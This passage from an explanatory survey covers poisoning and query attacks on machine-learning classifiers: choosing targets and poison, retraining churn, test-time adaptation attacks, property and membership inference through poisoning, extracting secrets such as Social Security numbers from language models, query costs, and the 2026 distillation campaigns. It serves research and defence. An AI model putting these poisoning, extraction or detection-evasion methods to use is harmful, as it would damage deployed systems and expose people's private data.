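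An attacker who chooses a good target could need much less poison. In a small test with ten images per group, attacks on the least stable images worked 70% of the time with 0.1% of the training set poisoned. Attacks on the most stable images worked about as often, 73% of the time, with 5% poisoned.

However, stability did not always predict an attack's success well. Among 200 randomly chosen planes, its correlation with success was only −0.14 for one attack and −0.51 for another. On a dataset with 200 classes, one attack succeeded on 66% of the most stable images and 25% of the least stable, the opposite of the expected pattern.

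An attacker with suitable data could estimate stability by training surrogate models, without querying the victim. Querying one finished model reveals only its predictions at the end of training.

### How easily the boundary bends

A more flexible model can change its predictions for one group without changing them much for others. Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Fragile Giants* by relabelling up to four-fifths of the training examples in a chosen subgroup. They ran 1,626 experiments on census records, internet comments and celebrity photographs.

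One subgroup was 314 non-toxic comments associated with Buddhism. Poisoning reduced accuracy on this group by 2 percentage points for the smallest language model and by 82 points for a larger one. With two relabelled examples for each clean one, the average damage across all subgroups was 89% greater for the largest models than for the smallest on the census data, 45% greater on the comments and 22% greater on the photographs.

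A simple experiment with two features suggests why. When the researchers poisoned one cluster of points, the boundary of a logistic regression hardly moved because nearby clusters with correct labels held it in place, but the boundary of a larger neural network bent around the poisoned cluster. An attacker who finds a bend in the boundary knows that the model isn't linear, but a flat stretch doesn't show how sharply the boundary would bend if they changed the training data there.

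Subgroup size also mattered. The smallest subgroups lost on average only 4 percentage points of accuracy in the comments and 9 in the photographs, even though the attack relabelled the same share of each subgroup. Rose and colleagues found that size was a poor predictor for linear classifiers, but they used different models and attacks, and they counted poison points instead of measuring lost accuracy.

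### The fewest labels to change

Some attackers can change labels but cannot add examples. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) examines how few labels such an attacker must change before some linear classifier fits all the labels and gives the target the desired class. The paper proves that this problem is NP-complete, so the exact answer may take too long to compute on a large dataset.

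They instead calculate lower and upper bounds. For the lower bound, they split the training set into small parts, solve the problem exactly for each part and add up the answers. For the upper bound, they train a classifier on the data plus many copies of the target with the desired label, then count how many of the original examples it gets wrong. Changing those labels would make the data consistent with that classifier.

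Across 15 datasets, the average upper bound ranged from about 1% to about 32% of the training examples. In one case, changing the labels of two handwritten zeros to "4" was enough for a linear classifier to read a third zero as a 4. The lower bounds were usually much smaller. For one dataset of clothing images, the average upper bound was about 1,390 labels and the average lower bound was close to zero.

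The definition is met if a suitable classifier exists, even if the defender's algorithm would not choose it. In the threshold example with class A ending at 3 and class B starting at 7, a threshold of 6 fits every training example and puts the target, at 5.5, in class A. By this definition, the attacker doesn't need to change any labels. But both algorithms in the example put the threshold at 5, so the target stays in class B.

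The experiments show the same gap. On the digit data, the attacker changed only 11 labels on average, but the retrained classifier gave the target the desired class 17% of the time. On census data the rate was 33%, and on one set of tweets it was close to 100%. Even an attacker who has the training data and knows that the victim uses a linear classifier may be wrong about whether the poison will work.

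### Poison far from the boundary

Choosing poison points well can matter as much as choosing the target. In one test on census data, Suya and colleagues compared their attack with an older one, giving both the same target model and knowledge and 1,630 poison points each. The victim's accuracy on the subgroup fell to 0.5% under the new attack but was 95.8% under the old one.

Poison points can be effective even when they are far from the boundary. In *Outlier-Oriented Poisoning Attack*, Paracha, Arshad and colleagues (2024) relabel the training examples furthest from it. They aim to reduce overall accuracy, not to change the label of one target. When they poisoned 15% of a small dataset of iris flowers, accuracy fell by 56% for Gaussian naive Bayes, 23% for a nearest-neighbour classifier, 18% for a random forest and 12% for a decision tree.

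Gaussian naive Bayes fits a bell curve to each feature in each class, so a mislabelled example far from the rest changes both the centre and width of the curve. A decision tree splits the data with a series of thresholds and can often isolate a few odd examples. The same rule for choosing poison can do very different amounts of damage to different learning algorithms.

An attacker who can relabel existing examples could query the classifier, use its predictions to estimate how far each example is from the boundary, and relabel the furthest ones. A reasonably accurate surrogate model might work just as well, since the most distant examples are usually easy to identify.

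Distant poison points are also easier to detect. *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (2018) gives an example with 25 training points in which a single poison point moves the boundary considerably. But if its feature values are not limited, such a point tends to lie far from the genuine data, where a filter can find it.

*Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (2018) proposes a defence against flipped labels that gives each training example the most common label among its nearest neighbours. This is especially likely to correct flipped labels far from the boundary, where almost all the neighbours belong to one class, but it is less reliable near the boundary, where the classes mix. An attacker who knows the boundary could place poison near it to avoid correction, but each point might then do less damage.

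For some linear classifiers, the attacker can choose effective poison without knowing the boundary. In *The Hammer and the Nut*, Cinà, Biggio and colleagues (2021) put poison where examples of one class are most common and label it as the other class. This is similar to adding points labelled A at class B's average in the threshold example. The attacker needs a sample of similar data, but not the training set, the model's parameters or any queries.

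In an example with two features, the full optimisation's best location for the poison was in a distant corner, while this simpler method put it in the middle of a class. The simpler method still reduced accuracy about as much as the full optimisation, and sometimes more, in tests on images of digits and everyday objects.

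## What changes when querying, poisoning and retraining alternate?

In practice, retraining can move the decision boundary even without poison, which the worked examples so far have left out. This movement is most likely to change predictions for inputs close to the boundary, which are also the easiest targets. An attacker who queries again after each retraining can correct for some of it. An attacker can also poison the model first so that later queries reveal more about its training data.

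### How much the boundary moves by itself

*Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) measures the change between two versions of a model as churn, the share of inputs that they classify differently. Accuracy alone does not determine churn. In the paper's example, the old model is right on 90% of inputs and the new one on 91%. They disagree on only 1% of inputs if the new model fixes some errors and makes no new ones, but on 19% if they make all their errors on different inputs. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) proves that churn cannot exceed the sum of the two error rates, which is also 19% in this example. A deterministic learning algorithm has no churn when it runs twice on the same data, however inaccurate it is.

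Neural network training usually involves random choices, such as the starting weights. In *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022) compared pictures of the decision boundaries from repeated training runs. Runs with the same architecture produced very similar boundaries, especially when the networks were very narrow or very wide, while changing the architecture visibly changed the boundaries. So an attacker's map of the boundary should stay accurate longer if the defender retrains the same type of network than if the defender switches to another.

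Two decision boundaries can be similar overall and still put a particular input on different sides. In *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, Prastalo and Jablonka (2026) trained a small neural network ten times on each of nine chemistry datasets, each time with a new random sample of the same training examples. On average, two retrained networks differed in accuracy by only 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points but disagreed on 8.0% to 21.8% of the test molecules.

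A spam filter that keeps most of its old mail would probably change less. Each random sample contained about 63% of the available examples, and two samples had only about 40% of the available examples in common. The datasets were also small, with 304 to 4,658 training examples. But more data did not get rid of churn. On one dataset, churn fell from 18.2% with 200 examples to 14.9% with 800, and was 16.1% with all 968.

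The 10% of molecules that a single model was least certain about accounted for 21% to 47% of all the changed labels, so they changed class about two to five times as often as average. On the three datasets with the most imbalanced classes, predictions for the rarer class were two to four times as unstable as those for the common one.

An attacker who gets confidence scores can query the classifier to find the inputs with the least certain predictions. An attacker with data similar to the training data could instead train two surrogates on different samples and find the inputs on which their predictions differ. When Prastalo and Jablonka tried this with the real training data, the 30% of molecules that looked most fragile after one extra retraining contained 48% to 83% of the changed labels.

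### What this does to a target near the old boundary

The earlier classifier has 100 examples in class A and a threshold midway between the two class averages, 0 and 10. The attacker finds the threshold at 5 and calculates how many poison points, all with the value 10, would put a target in class A. Suppose that ordinary changes in class A's data would have moved the threshold up or down by 0.2 without any poison.

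| Target | Points needed, threshold otherwise at 4.8 | Points needed, threshold still at 5 | Points needed, threshold otherwise at 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| 7 | 74 | 67 | 61 |

The same boundary movement causes a proportionally larger shortfall for the closer target. If the threshold drops to 4.8, an attacker who prepared 12 poison points for the closer target is a quarter short, while one who prepared 67 for the further target is about a tenth short. But the closer target still needs far fewer points, because 16 are enough even after the drop. An attacker who expects the boundary to move should therefore add some extra poison, and has little reason to switch to a more distant target.

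A target close enough to the decision boundary may change class after retraining even without poison, then change back at the next retraining. That may be enough for a spammer who needs one message to get through on one day. An attacker who wants a lasting effect has to push the boundary well past the target, which takes more poison and offsets part of the advantage of choosing a close target.

Defenders can reduce churn by training several models on different samples of the data and averaging their predictions, a method called bagging. In Prastalo and Jablonka's tests, bagging with five models cut churn by 40% to 54% without reducing accuracy. It would probably also keep an attacker's map of the decision boundary accurate for longer. But bagging also changes how the model responds to poison, and these tests used only clean data, so they don't establish whether it makes poisoning easier overall.

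### What repeated rounds add

In the iterated game described earlier, the attacker can query after every retraining and adjust the next batch of poison. The simplest feedback is whether the target's label changed. If it did not, the attacker can still find out whether the poison is working by measuring how far the boundary moved towards the target.

Feedback can also reveal things that no number of queries to the original classifier would show, such as the size of the training set. In the threshold example, if the attacker adds a test dose of 10 poison points with the value 10, the threshold moves to about 5.45 if class A has 100 examples and to about 5.005 if it has 10,000. An attacker who knows the learning algorithm and the class averages can work backwards from the shift. If $k$ points move the threshold by $s$, the number of examples in class A was

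$$n = k\left(\frac{5}{s}-1\right)$$

A test dose can also help identify the algorithm. An extra example far inside class B moves a threshold that depends on the class averages, but not one that depends only on the closest examples of opposite classes.

These tests work only if the shift is larger than the boundary's ordinary movement. If new data moves the threshold by 0.2 at each retraining, the attacker will probably notice a shift of 0.45 but not one of 0.005. When the training set is large, a useful test can take nearly as many poison points as the attack. With 10,000 examples in class A, a shift of 0.45 takes about 990 poison points, and capturing the target at 5.5 takes 1,112.

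In a classifier with many features, the attacker can reduce this problem by also querying a comparison group of inputs that are about as close to the boundary as the target but unlikely to be affected by the poison. If a third of the comparison group changes class at the next retraining, a change in the target's class is weak evidence that the poison worked.

Slow retraining gives the attacker fewer rounds, and the ordinary mail changes from one round to the next. If the schedule is irregular, the attacker also has to keep querying to notice that the model has changed, and may not know which batch of poison the new version includes. With fast retraining, the attacker's estimate of the decision boundary goes out of date sooner, but the attacker has more chances to correct it.

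How long the defender keeps old data also matters. If the defender never deletes any, the points the attacker added in earlier tests still contribute to the final attack. If the defender trains only on the last three months of data, those points drop out after three months and the attacker has to replace them.

In some systems, a model's decisions affect what data it learns from next. An advertising system, for example, shows the ads its current model selects and then learns from people's reactions. *Anti-Distillation* (2020) points out that two nearly identical models can diverge widely this way, because each ends up with different data. A small change from poisoning might grow through the same process, and the attacker would have trouble predicting that growth from one round of queries.

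### When a query is also training data

Some systems learn from every input they classify, so the attacker does not have to wait for a scheduled retraining. Suppose the threshold classifier adds each new input to its training data with the label it predicted, and both classes start with 100 examples. The attacker sends ten inputs at 4.9, just inside class A. These raise class A's average, and the threshold moves to about 5.22. The attacker then sends 15 inputs at 5.2, which the classifier now also puts in class A. After these 25 queries, the threshold has passed the target at 5.5 without the attacker choosing any labels.

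The drawback is that measuring the boundary now also moves it. For example, a query at 7 would join class B, lower that class's average and push the threshold slightly away from the target.

In test-time adaptation, an image classifier adjusts itself to the unlabelled images it receives, for instance when fog makes road signs look different from those in its training data. *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2023) presented the first poisoning attacks on four such methods.

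Their attacker knows which adaptation method the victim uses and has images similar to its training data, but does not know its architecture or parameters. The attacker's "query access" only allows sending images to the victim, not seeing its predictions. The attacker prepares all the poison without querying the victim, usually with a surrogate model trained on the attacker's own images.

The poison depends on the method. TENT adjusts the model to make its predictions on the latest batch of images more confident, so the attacker sends images altered to make the surrogate as unsure as possible. DUA keeps running averages of signals inside the network, which the attacker can disrupt without a surrogate by sending ordinary images with random noise added. Ten noisy images reduced the accuracy of one DUA model, which sorted images into 100 classes, from 76.20% to 41.83%. TENT was harder to poison.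 Forty batches of 200 images lowered one model's accuracy by 12.5 percentage points on foggy images and 15.2 points on low-contrast ones.

Poisoned images did much more damage when they came last. A DUA model's accuracy on blurred images was 44.43% after it received 500 ordinary blurred images followed by 500 poisoned ones, and 66.17% when the poisoned images came first. When 500 ordinary images followed the poisoned ones, accuracy was almost the same whether the attacker had sent 50 poisoned images or 500. The attacker therefore has to keep sending poisoned images, or send them just before the images they want the model to get wrong, but Cong and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot control the order.

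### Measuring the value of feedback

Su, Li and colleagues argue in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (2024) that earlier studies overstated the danger. They object to DIA, a 2023 attack, because its attacker could read the live model's parameters and see other users' images. They also object that Cong and colleagues' attacker delivers the poison before adaptation begins, although Cong and colleagues did test streams that mixed poisoned and ordinary images.

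The attacker in the new study knows the model's original parameters, which may be public, but not its current ones. They see only the model's predictions for their own images. Ordinary query attacks work poorly here because they send many versions of the same image to a fixed model, whereas this model changes with each query. Every query also counts towards the attacker's budget.

The attacker instead keeps a surrogate up to date. After sending each batch of poison, they adjust the surrogate to match the confidence scores the victim returned, then use it to make the next batch. Su and colleagues compared this with poison made from the original model without feedback, and with poison made from the live model. They tested both images that leave the model unsure between several wrong classes and images that it confidently puts in one wrong class. The table shows the error rate on other users'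 images, averaged over three adaptation methods.

| Model used to make the poison | 10 classes, unsure | 10 classes, confident | 100 classes, unsure | 100 classes, confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 18.9% | 18.9% | 41.4% | 41.4% |
| Original model, no feedback | 26.4% | 27.7% | 54.9% | 45.2% |
| Surrogate updated with feedback | 42.7% | 42.0% | 62.0% | 54.8% |
| Live model | 42.5% | 45.5% | 61.6% | 57.3% |

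Feedback added 7 to 16 percentage points to the error rate and made the attack nearly as damaging as one with full access to the live model. In all these tests, the attacker also made the poisoned images resemble ordinary images in the network's internal features. Without that step, feedback added at most 2.6 points, and in one case it made the attack 6.1 points weaker.

The adaptation method made an even bigger difference. On the ten-class images, the "unsure" poison raised TENT's error rate from 19.7% to 73.9%. The same poison raised the error rate of ROID, which averages its parameters over time, from 16.4% to only 17.0%, and the "confident" poison raised it to 19.1%. On a larger set of images, the best attack raised the average error rate of four methods from 60.3% to 68.0%.

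So feedback can help a poisoner considerably when the victim learns from every batch. But this attacker started with the victim's original parameters, received confidence scores and only wanted to do general damage. An attacker who is targeting one email, and who gets only hard labels from a filter that retrains monthly, would have much less information to guide the poisoning.

### Poisoning a model to learn about its data

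An attacker can also poison first and query afterwards to learn about the training data. Inferring a property of that data is difficult when the property has little effect on the classifier's predictions, so *Property Inference from Poisoning* (Chase, Ghosh and Mahloujifar, 2021) uses poison to make some predictions depend on the property.

Suppose several companies pool 1,000 emails to train a spam filter. One of them supplies 100 emails and wants to know whether 30% or 70% of the other 900 are negative in tone. It contributes negative emails and labels them all as spam. The poison then competes with either 270 or 630 genuine negative emails.

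Now consider an ambiguous type of negative email that is spam 37% of the time. If there are 270 genuine negative emails, the poison raises the share of this type labelled as spam to 54%. If there are 630, the share rises only to 46%. An accurate learning algorithm would therefore call these emails spam in the first case and legitimate in the second, and the attacker can find out which with a query. (This assumes that the poison contains the same mix of negative emails as the genuine data.)

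More generally, let $p$ be the share of the training set that is poison, $t$ the share of genuine examples with the property, and $q$ the probability that a genuine example of a certain type, with the property, is spam. After the poisoning, that probability becomes

$$q' = \frac{p+t(1-p)\,q}{p+t(1-p)}$$

The best possible classifier predicts spam if $q'$ is above one half, which happens when

$$q > \frac{1}{2}-\frac{p}{2t(1-p)}$$

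In the example, this cutoff is about 0.31 if 30% of the genuine emails are negative and 0.42 if 70% are. The predicted label of any negative email with a value of $q$ between the two shows which percentage is correct. Without poison, the cutoff is 0.5 in both cases, so the labels are the same. Chase and colleagues prove that the attack succeeds with high probability if the learning algorithm is close enough to the best possible one and there are enough ambiguous inputs.

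The practical version works as follows.

1. The attacker trains many models on their own data and picks inputs on which these models disagree.
2. They train hundreds of surrogates on poisoned data, half with one value of the property and half with the other, and record the labels each surrogate gives the chosen inputs.
3. They train a simple linear model to tell the two groups of surrogates apart from these labels.
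4. They query the victim on the same inputs and give its labels to the linear model.

The attack used 500 queries against a spam filter and 1,000 against a classifier that predicted income from census records, and needed only hard labels. With 9% to 10% of the training set poisoned, the attacker guessed correctly more than 90% of the time for every property tested. These included whether 5% or 10% of emails were negative and whether 40% or 60% of people in the census data were women. The attack also worked for a random feature added to the data. An earlier attack that used no poison but had access to all the model's parameters did barely better than chance on that feature.

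Past a certain point, adding more poison reduced the attack's accuracy. For the tone of emails, accuracy began to fall before poison made up 20% of the data, and for the random feature it fell from around 30%. If nearly all the data are poison, the predictions reveal little about the rest.

Guessing between two values the attacker picked in advance is easier than estimating an unknown share. As with other property inference attacks, the attacker needs suitable data and knowledge of the learning algorithm. The attack takes far more poison than the dictionary attack on SpamBayes, so it makes sense only if the information is valuable in itself.

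### Exposing who is in the training set

Poison can also make membership inference easier. In *Amplifying Membership Exposure via Data Poisoning* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2022), the attacker chooses a class, such as airplanes, and adds their own mislabeled airplane pictures. The network can't fit both these and the correctly labeled ones by learning what airplanes generally look like, so it has to bend its boundary around individual pictures. It then tends to be more confident about the correctly labeled airplanes it was trained on than about new ones.

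The researchers measured how often a training example got a higher membership score than an example from outside the training set, where chance would give 50%. On small colour photographs, adding one poison point for every ten clean examples raised the average rate from 60–73%, depending on the network, to 89–94%. The networks' overall accuracy fell by about 3 percentage points.

It was still hard for the attacker to be sure whether any one picture was in the training set. When only 1% of outside examples were wrongly labeled as training examples, the attacker correctly identified about 3% to 7% of the training examples, compared with about 1% before the poisoning. The attack also did little when the attacker's pictures came from a different dataset, so it is less useful for finding out whether an attacker's substitute data resemble the victim's.

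In a less conspicuous version, the attacker subtly alters pictures of other classes so that part of the network processes them as it would airplanes, but keeps their correct labels. This version raised the average to between 83% and 87%, but had almost no effect if the victim also retrained that part of the network. Adding a penalty on large weights during training, a common way to prevent overfitting, lowered the average to between 51% and 54% under either attack, but also reduced accuracy.

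### Extracting text the attacker has never seen

*Loss Landscape Poisoning*, from June 2026, goes further and tries to recover secrets word for word from language models. The attacker might know that the training data contain a sentence giving a person's Social Security number, but not the number itself. They add about 100 copies of the sentence with random numbers and arrange for training to make these wrong numbers less likely, while the genuine record makes the true number more likely. The model then returns the true number when the attacker enters the start of the sentence.

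In the most powerful version, the attacker changes the training procedure to push the model away from the wrong numbers. An attacker who can only add data instead puts a string of tokens (words or parts of words) in front of each false record. They use a surrogate model with the victim's architecture to choose the string so that ordinary training has roughly the same effect.

The experiments covered nine language models, from 82 million to 13 billion parameters, with 100 secrets each. Without poisoning, at most 1% of the secrets had more than a 50% chance of appearing in the model's reply. That share rose to 99% or 100% when the attacker could change the training procedure, and to between 54% and 100% when the attacker could only add data. A secret with a 50% chance of appearing in each reply has a 75% chance of appearing within two tries, so the attack needs very few queries.

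As in property inference, the attack worked best with a moderate amount of poison. In a test on one secret, the true number's probability was 9% with 50 false records and 44% with 100, but the attack was weaker with 500 or 1,000. By the time the attacker can query the finished model, it is too late to change the amount, so they would have to find the best amount with a surrogate or over several rounds.

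Differential privacy is a defence that limits how much any single training example can affect a model, usually by adding noise during training. It stopped the poisoned model from producing the secret. The paper proposes a way around this defence: the attacker obtains the probability the model assigns to each of many candidate numbers and looks for one that is much more likely than similar numbers. But the true number ranked first only when the noise was too low to give a meaningful privacy guarantee. With the weakest finite guarantee tested, it ranked in the top 50 but not the top five, and with stronger guarantees only in the top 100. Models with those guarantees were also much worse at predicting text. This second attack requires a service that reveals the probability of text the attacker chooses, which ordinary replies don't include.

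## How close do deployed services come to unlimited queries?

For most of the attacks described so far, commercial prediction services come close to offering unlimited queries. Ten thousand predictions from an image service cost less than $50 and take about six minutes. A billion would cost at least hundreds of thousands of dollars and could take more than a year. Outsiders have much less access to many other classifiers. The sender of an email, for example, doesn't see the spam filter's decision. A company that notices thousands of strange queries may also close the accounts that sent them.

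### Price and speed

Image services usually charge for each image. According to Google Cloud's *Vision API Product Search pricing*, customers in June 2026 got their first 1,000 images each month free, then paid $4.50 per 1,000 up to 5 million and $1.80 per 1,000 from there to 20 million. This service matches photographs to products in a catalogue, so it is not an ordinary classifier, and its prices give only a rough idea of what a prediction costs. Oracle charged much less for image classification in 2025, at $250 for a million images.

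Prices in 2018 were in the same range. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) reported that Clarifai charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 images, after the first 2,500, for a classifier that detects pictures unsuitable for work.

Google Cloud also limited its product search to 1,800 requests a minute. The table shows what three query totals would cost at these prices and how long they would take at that rate, assuming one image per request.

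| Queries | Google Cloud, 2026 | Oracle, 2025 | Clarifai, 2018 | Time at 1,800 a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $40.50 | $2.50 | $18 | 6 minutes |
| 1 million | $4,496 | $250 | $2,394 | 9 hours |
| 1 billion | about $2 million | $250,000 | about $2.4 million | 386 days |

The Google Cloud figure for a billion queries assumes that the attacker spreads them over 13 months and that the lowest price also applies above 20 million images a month.

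Most attacks need far fewer queries. The property inference attack on a spam filter used 500, which would fit within Google Cloud's free allowance. Finding the whole boundary of a linear classifier with 1,000 features takes about 16,000 hard-label queries, which would cost about $68 and take nine minutes. Recovering the exact parameters of a neural network can take many more. The attack on small four-layer networks used 5.3 billion, which would cost $1.3 million even at Oracle's price and take more than five years at 1,800 a minute.

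Retraining can limit a poisoner more than the price of queries does. The attacker can safely combine answers into one map of the boundary only if they all come from the same version of the classifier. At 1,800 queries a minute, a classifier that retrains every 30 days allows about 78 million queries per version, and one that retrains daily allows 2.6 million. If a classifier changed every five minutes, as often as Proofpoint said it updated its spam rules, the attacker would get 9,000 queries per version. Older answers stay useful if the boundary hardly moves, but the attacker has to use some queries to check that.

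Google Cloud lets customers put up to 16 images in one request, but it also limits the number of images separately. Sending images in batches helps some attacks more than others. The random nudges used to estimate the boundary's direction can all be sent together, but in a binary search each query depends on the previous answer. An attacker can instead test 16 evenly spaced points at once, which shrinks the interval 17-fold. Five such requests shrink it more than a millionfold, where an ordinary binary search would need 20 requests, but the attacker pays for 80 images instead of 20.

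Customers can ask Google Cloud to raise the limit on its general image service. Google Cloud requires a justification and reviews each request, so an attacker would have to invent a plausible business or use several accounts.

### Sending any input

An image service accepts any picture, including random noise, which makes it more open than a spam filter that only sees deliverable emails. But an ordinary image file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Once a binary search has halved the line between two pictures eight times, the colour values at the two ends of the remaining segment differ by at most one step, so further halving gains little.

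This is precise enough to estimate how far a target is from the boundary, but probably not for the attacks that recover a network's parameters. Those attacks rely on finding tiny bends in the boundary and are designed for an attacker who can submit any list of numbers as input.

### How much the answer contains

Ilyas and colleagues defined three settings to study how well attacks would work against services that return less than a full list of probabilities. In the query-limited setting, the attacker sees the probability of every class but can send only a limited number of queries. In the partial-information setting, the attacker sees scores for only the top few classes, as with Google Cloud's image labelling service. In the label-only setting, the attacker sees labels but no scores, as with a photo app that tags pictures.

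They tested an evasion attack for each setting on a standard image classifier. The attacker had to change a picture slightly so that the classifier gave it one particular wrong class, chosen at random. In the last two settings, the attacker saw only the top class. The final column shows the cost at Clarifai's 2018 price.

| What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries | Cost of the median attack |
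|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of every class | 99.2% | 11,550 | $22 |
| Top class and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 | $113 |
| Top class only | 90% | 2.7 million | about $6,500 |

Without a score, the attacker can't tell whether a small change to the picture has helped unless the label flips. Ilyas and colleagues estimated a score by adding random noise to the picture many times and counting how often the attacker's target class appeared. Each estimate took 50 queries, which accounts for most of the 54-fold difference between the last two rows.

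"Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information" describes an attack on Google Cloud's image-labelling service. The service returned up to ten classes, with scores that were not probabilities, and Google did not publish a list of possible classes. The attack altered a photograph of skiers so that the service labelled it "dog" with a score of 91%. This was one demonstration, so it doesn't show how often the attack would work.

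Attacks have become much more efficient since 2018, but how much detail the classifier returns still matters when queries are scarce. In Suya and colleagues' *SoK*, attacks that saw every score almost always succeeded within 10,000 queries, while the best hard-label attack succeeded 20% of the time and the paper's own attack, which used only the top class's score, just over 30%. Hiding the scores therefore makes a query limit more effective. It would hinder an attacker with unlimited queries much less, since they could make up for the missing scores by sending more queries.

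Prior knowledge can save an attacker even more queries than more informative answers from the classifier. Suya and colleagues compared attackers who all had four surrogate models and could see every score. An attack that ignored the surrogates needed 2,317 queries on average. When they instead found altered images that fooled the surrogates, tried those on the victim, and ran the query attack only where they failed, the average fell to 117 queries, with the same 100% success rate. At the other extreme, one method for copying a classifier of small colour photographs without using any data needs at least 4 million queries, which would cost about $18,000 at Google Cloud's prices.

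So an attack's success rate means little unless we know what access the attacker had. Suya and colleagues also found little research on the case they consider most realistic, in which an attacker has plenty of data that only partly resemble the victim's.

Requesting more detail about an image can also cost more. Google Cloud's general image service bills each type of analysis separately, so an attacker who asks it to detect faces and label objects in the same picture pays for two units.

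### Explanations

Some services return an explanation with each prediction. The 2026 *SoK* on explanations covers 25 studies of attacks that use them. It points out that researchers call a service "black-box" whether it returns only a label or a full gradient, which shows how the model's output would change if each feature changed slightly. Both kinds of service hide the parameters, but the gradient can be almost as useful to an attacker as the parameters.

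In a linear classifier, one gradient gives all the weights. In the earlier example with the total $2a+b-4$, the gradient at any point is $(2, 1)$. The attacker can then find the constant with a single binary search. With 1,000 features, this replaces about 16,000 hard-label queries with a few dozen.

Gradients reduce the number of queries needed to copy neural networks too. In one experiment the survey describes, a copy of a handwritten-digit classifier reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 label queries. A copy of a network that classified small colour photographs reached 81% accuracy after 2.5 million queries, while a method without gradients used 20 million.

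Other explanations help an attacker less. In one study, explanations of which parts of each picture mattered raised the accuracy of copied image classifiers by about 1 percentage point on handwritten digits and by 9 on a set of colour photographs. Another attack needed only 100 queries to copy a simple model of breast cancer data but failed with explanations of individual pixels.

If a service stops providing explanations, an attacker can still compute some of them from its predictions. Severi and colleagues' attacker did this with SHAP but needed many extra queries. An attacker may also obtain explanations that the service gave other customers, and a limit on the attacker's own queries wouldn't prevent that.

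Most explanations describe the current model, so they don't solve the poisoner's problem of predicting how the next one will differ. Influence functions come closer to what a poisoner needs because they estimate how much each training example contributed to a prediction. But the one study in the survey that used them assumed access that normally only the model's owner has.

### Indirect feedback from spam filters

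A spammer can't buy predictions from someone's spam filter. In an early test of what spammers can learn without them, the programmer John Graham-Cumming tried two attacks in 2004 on POPFile, a filter that learns from its user's own mail and scores words much as SpamBayes does.

Graham-Cumming tested two attacks on the spam filter POPFile. In the passive attack, the spammer added random words to a short spam message and got no feedback. POPFile let through only 0.04% of these messages. In the active attack, each message also contained a web bug, so the spammer could see which ones the user had opened and use this feedback to train a second filter as a surrogate. After sending 10,000 messages to one user, the spammer had a small set of words that could get spam past that user's filter.

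This is the same number of queries as in the first row of the price table, but they are much less useful to the spammer. When a web bug sends no signal, the filter may have blocked the message, or the user may not have opened it. If the user's email program doesn't load remote images, the spammer learns nothing. The words also work only for one person's filter, so repeating the attack for a million people would take 10 billion messages.

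Both attacks were evasion because neither depended on changing the filter, although people called such attacks "Bayesian poisoning". The same messages can become poison if the filter learns from them. According to Virus Bulletin, the email filtering company Postini claimed that when users correct a filter's mistakes, the filter learns to treat the ordinary words in the spam as suspicious and may start to block good mail.

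Suya and colleagues give the example of an attacker who sends malware to a victim but gets no feedback, because they can't query the victim's malware detector. The attacker could buy the same product and query their own copy as often as they like, which would be close to unlimited access if every customer had the same model. A purchased copy would be less useful against a product like Proofpoint's newer engine, which adjusts its model for each recipient.

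### Large-scale querying in 2026

The largest campaigns that companies have documented were attempts to copy language models, not to map a classifier's boundary or poison it, but they show how many queries a determined organisation can send. They used distillation, in which a company sends prompts to a stronger model and trains its own model on the replies. Companies often distil their own models, but the providers in these cases had not given permission.

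Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of sending more than 16 million prompts through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of fewer than 700 per account. It attributed over 150,000 of the prompts to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 13 million to MiniMax.

Anthropic noticed unusual volumes of repetitive prompts about a few valuable skills, such as programming. Each prompt looked harmless by itself. Some accounts also shared payment methods and sent prompts in synchronised patterns. Anthropic then used IP addresses and other technical records to link the accounts to particular companies.

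Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Closing accounts had limited effect because resellers replaced them. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of other customers.

A campaign against OpenAI in July used even fewer prompts per account. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI found 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users over two days, an average of four each. No reasonable limit on individual accounts would have stopped the campaign. OpenAI says it fully disrupted the campaign on July 28, about four weeks after the first signs. By then, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation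 campaign* says the users were trying to extract the model's reasoning, which the company normally withholds.

OpenAI linked a core group of these users to Moonshot AI but, as Johnson notes, published no technical evidence for the link. Anthropic and OpenAI also compete with the companies they accuse. The US government made similar accusations in September, when the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) published a joint advisory on distillation. The agencies named six Chinese companies and said these companies had sent millions of requests to American models through several routes since at least late 2024.

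Sixteen million queries are more than enough for nearly every attack discussed so far, apart from recovering a neural network's parameters. Sending that many to an ordinary image service in one month would cost about $42,000 at Google Cloud's prices. But the companies in these cases are accused of using thousands of accounts and a network of resellers. A lone spammer is unlikely to have the same resources, and no campaign in these reports comes close to a billion queries against one provider.

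### Looking for patterns across queries

A provider can look for suspicious patterns in one account's queries or across many accounts. Many boundary searches are easy to recognise in principle. A binary search sends inputs that get closer and closer together, and HopSkipJumpAttack sends at least 100 slightly different versions of the same picture at each step. Ordinary customers rarely do this, so a defence can record recent queries and flag nearly identical inputs.

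A defence of this kind that catches standard query attacks may do much worse against adaptive attackers, who know about it and change their queries to avoid detection. A detection rate measured only on standard attacks is therefore probably too optimistic.

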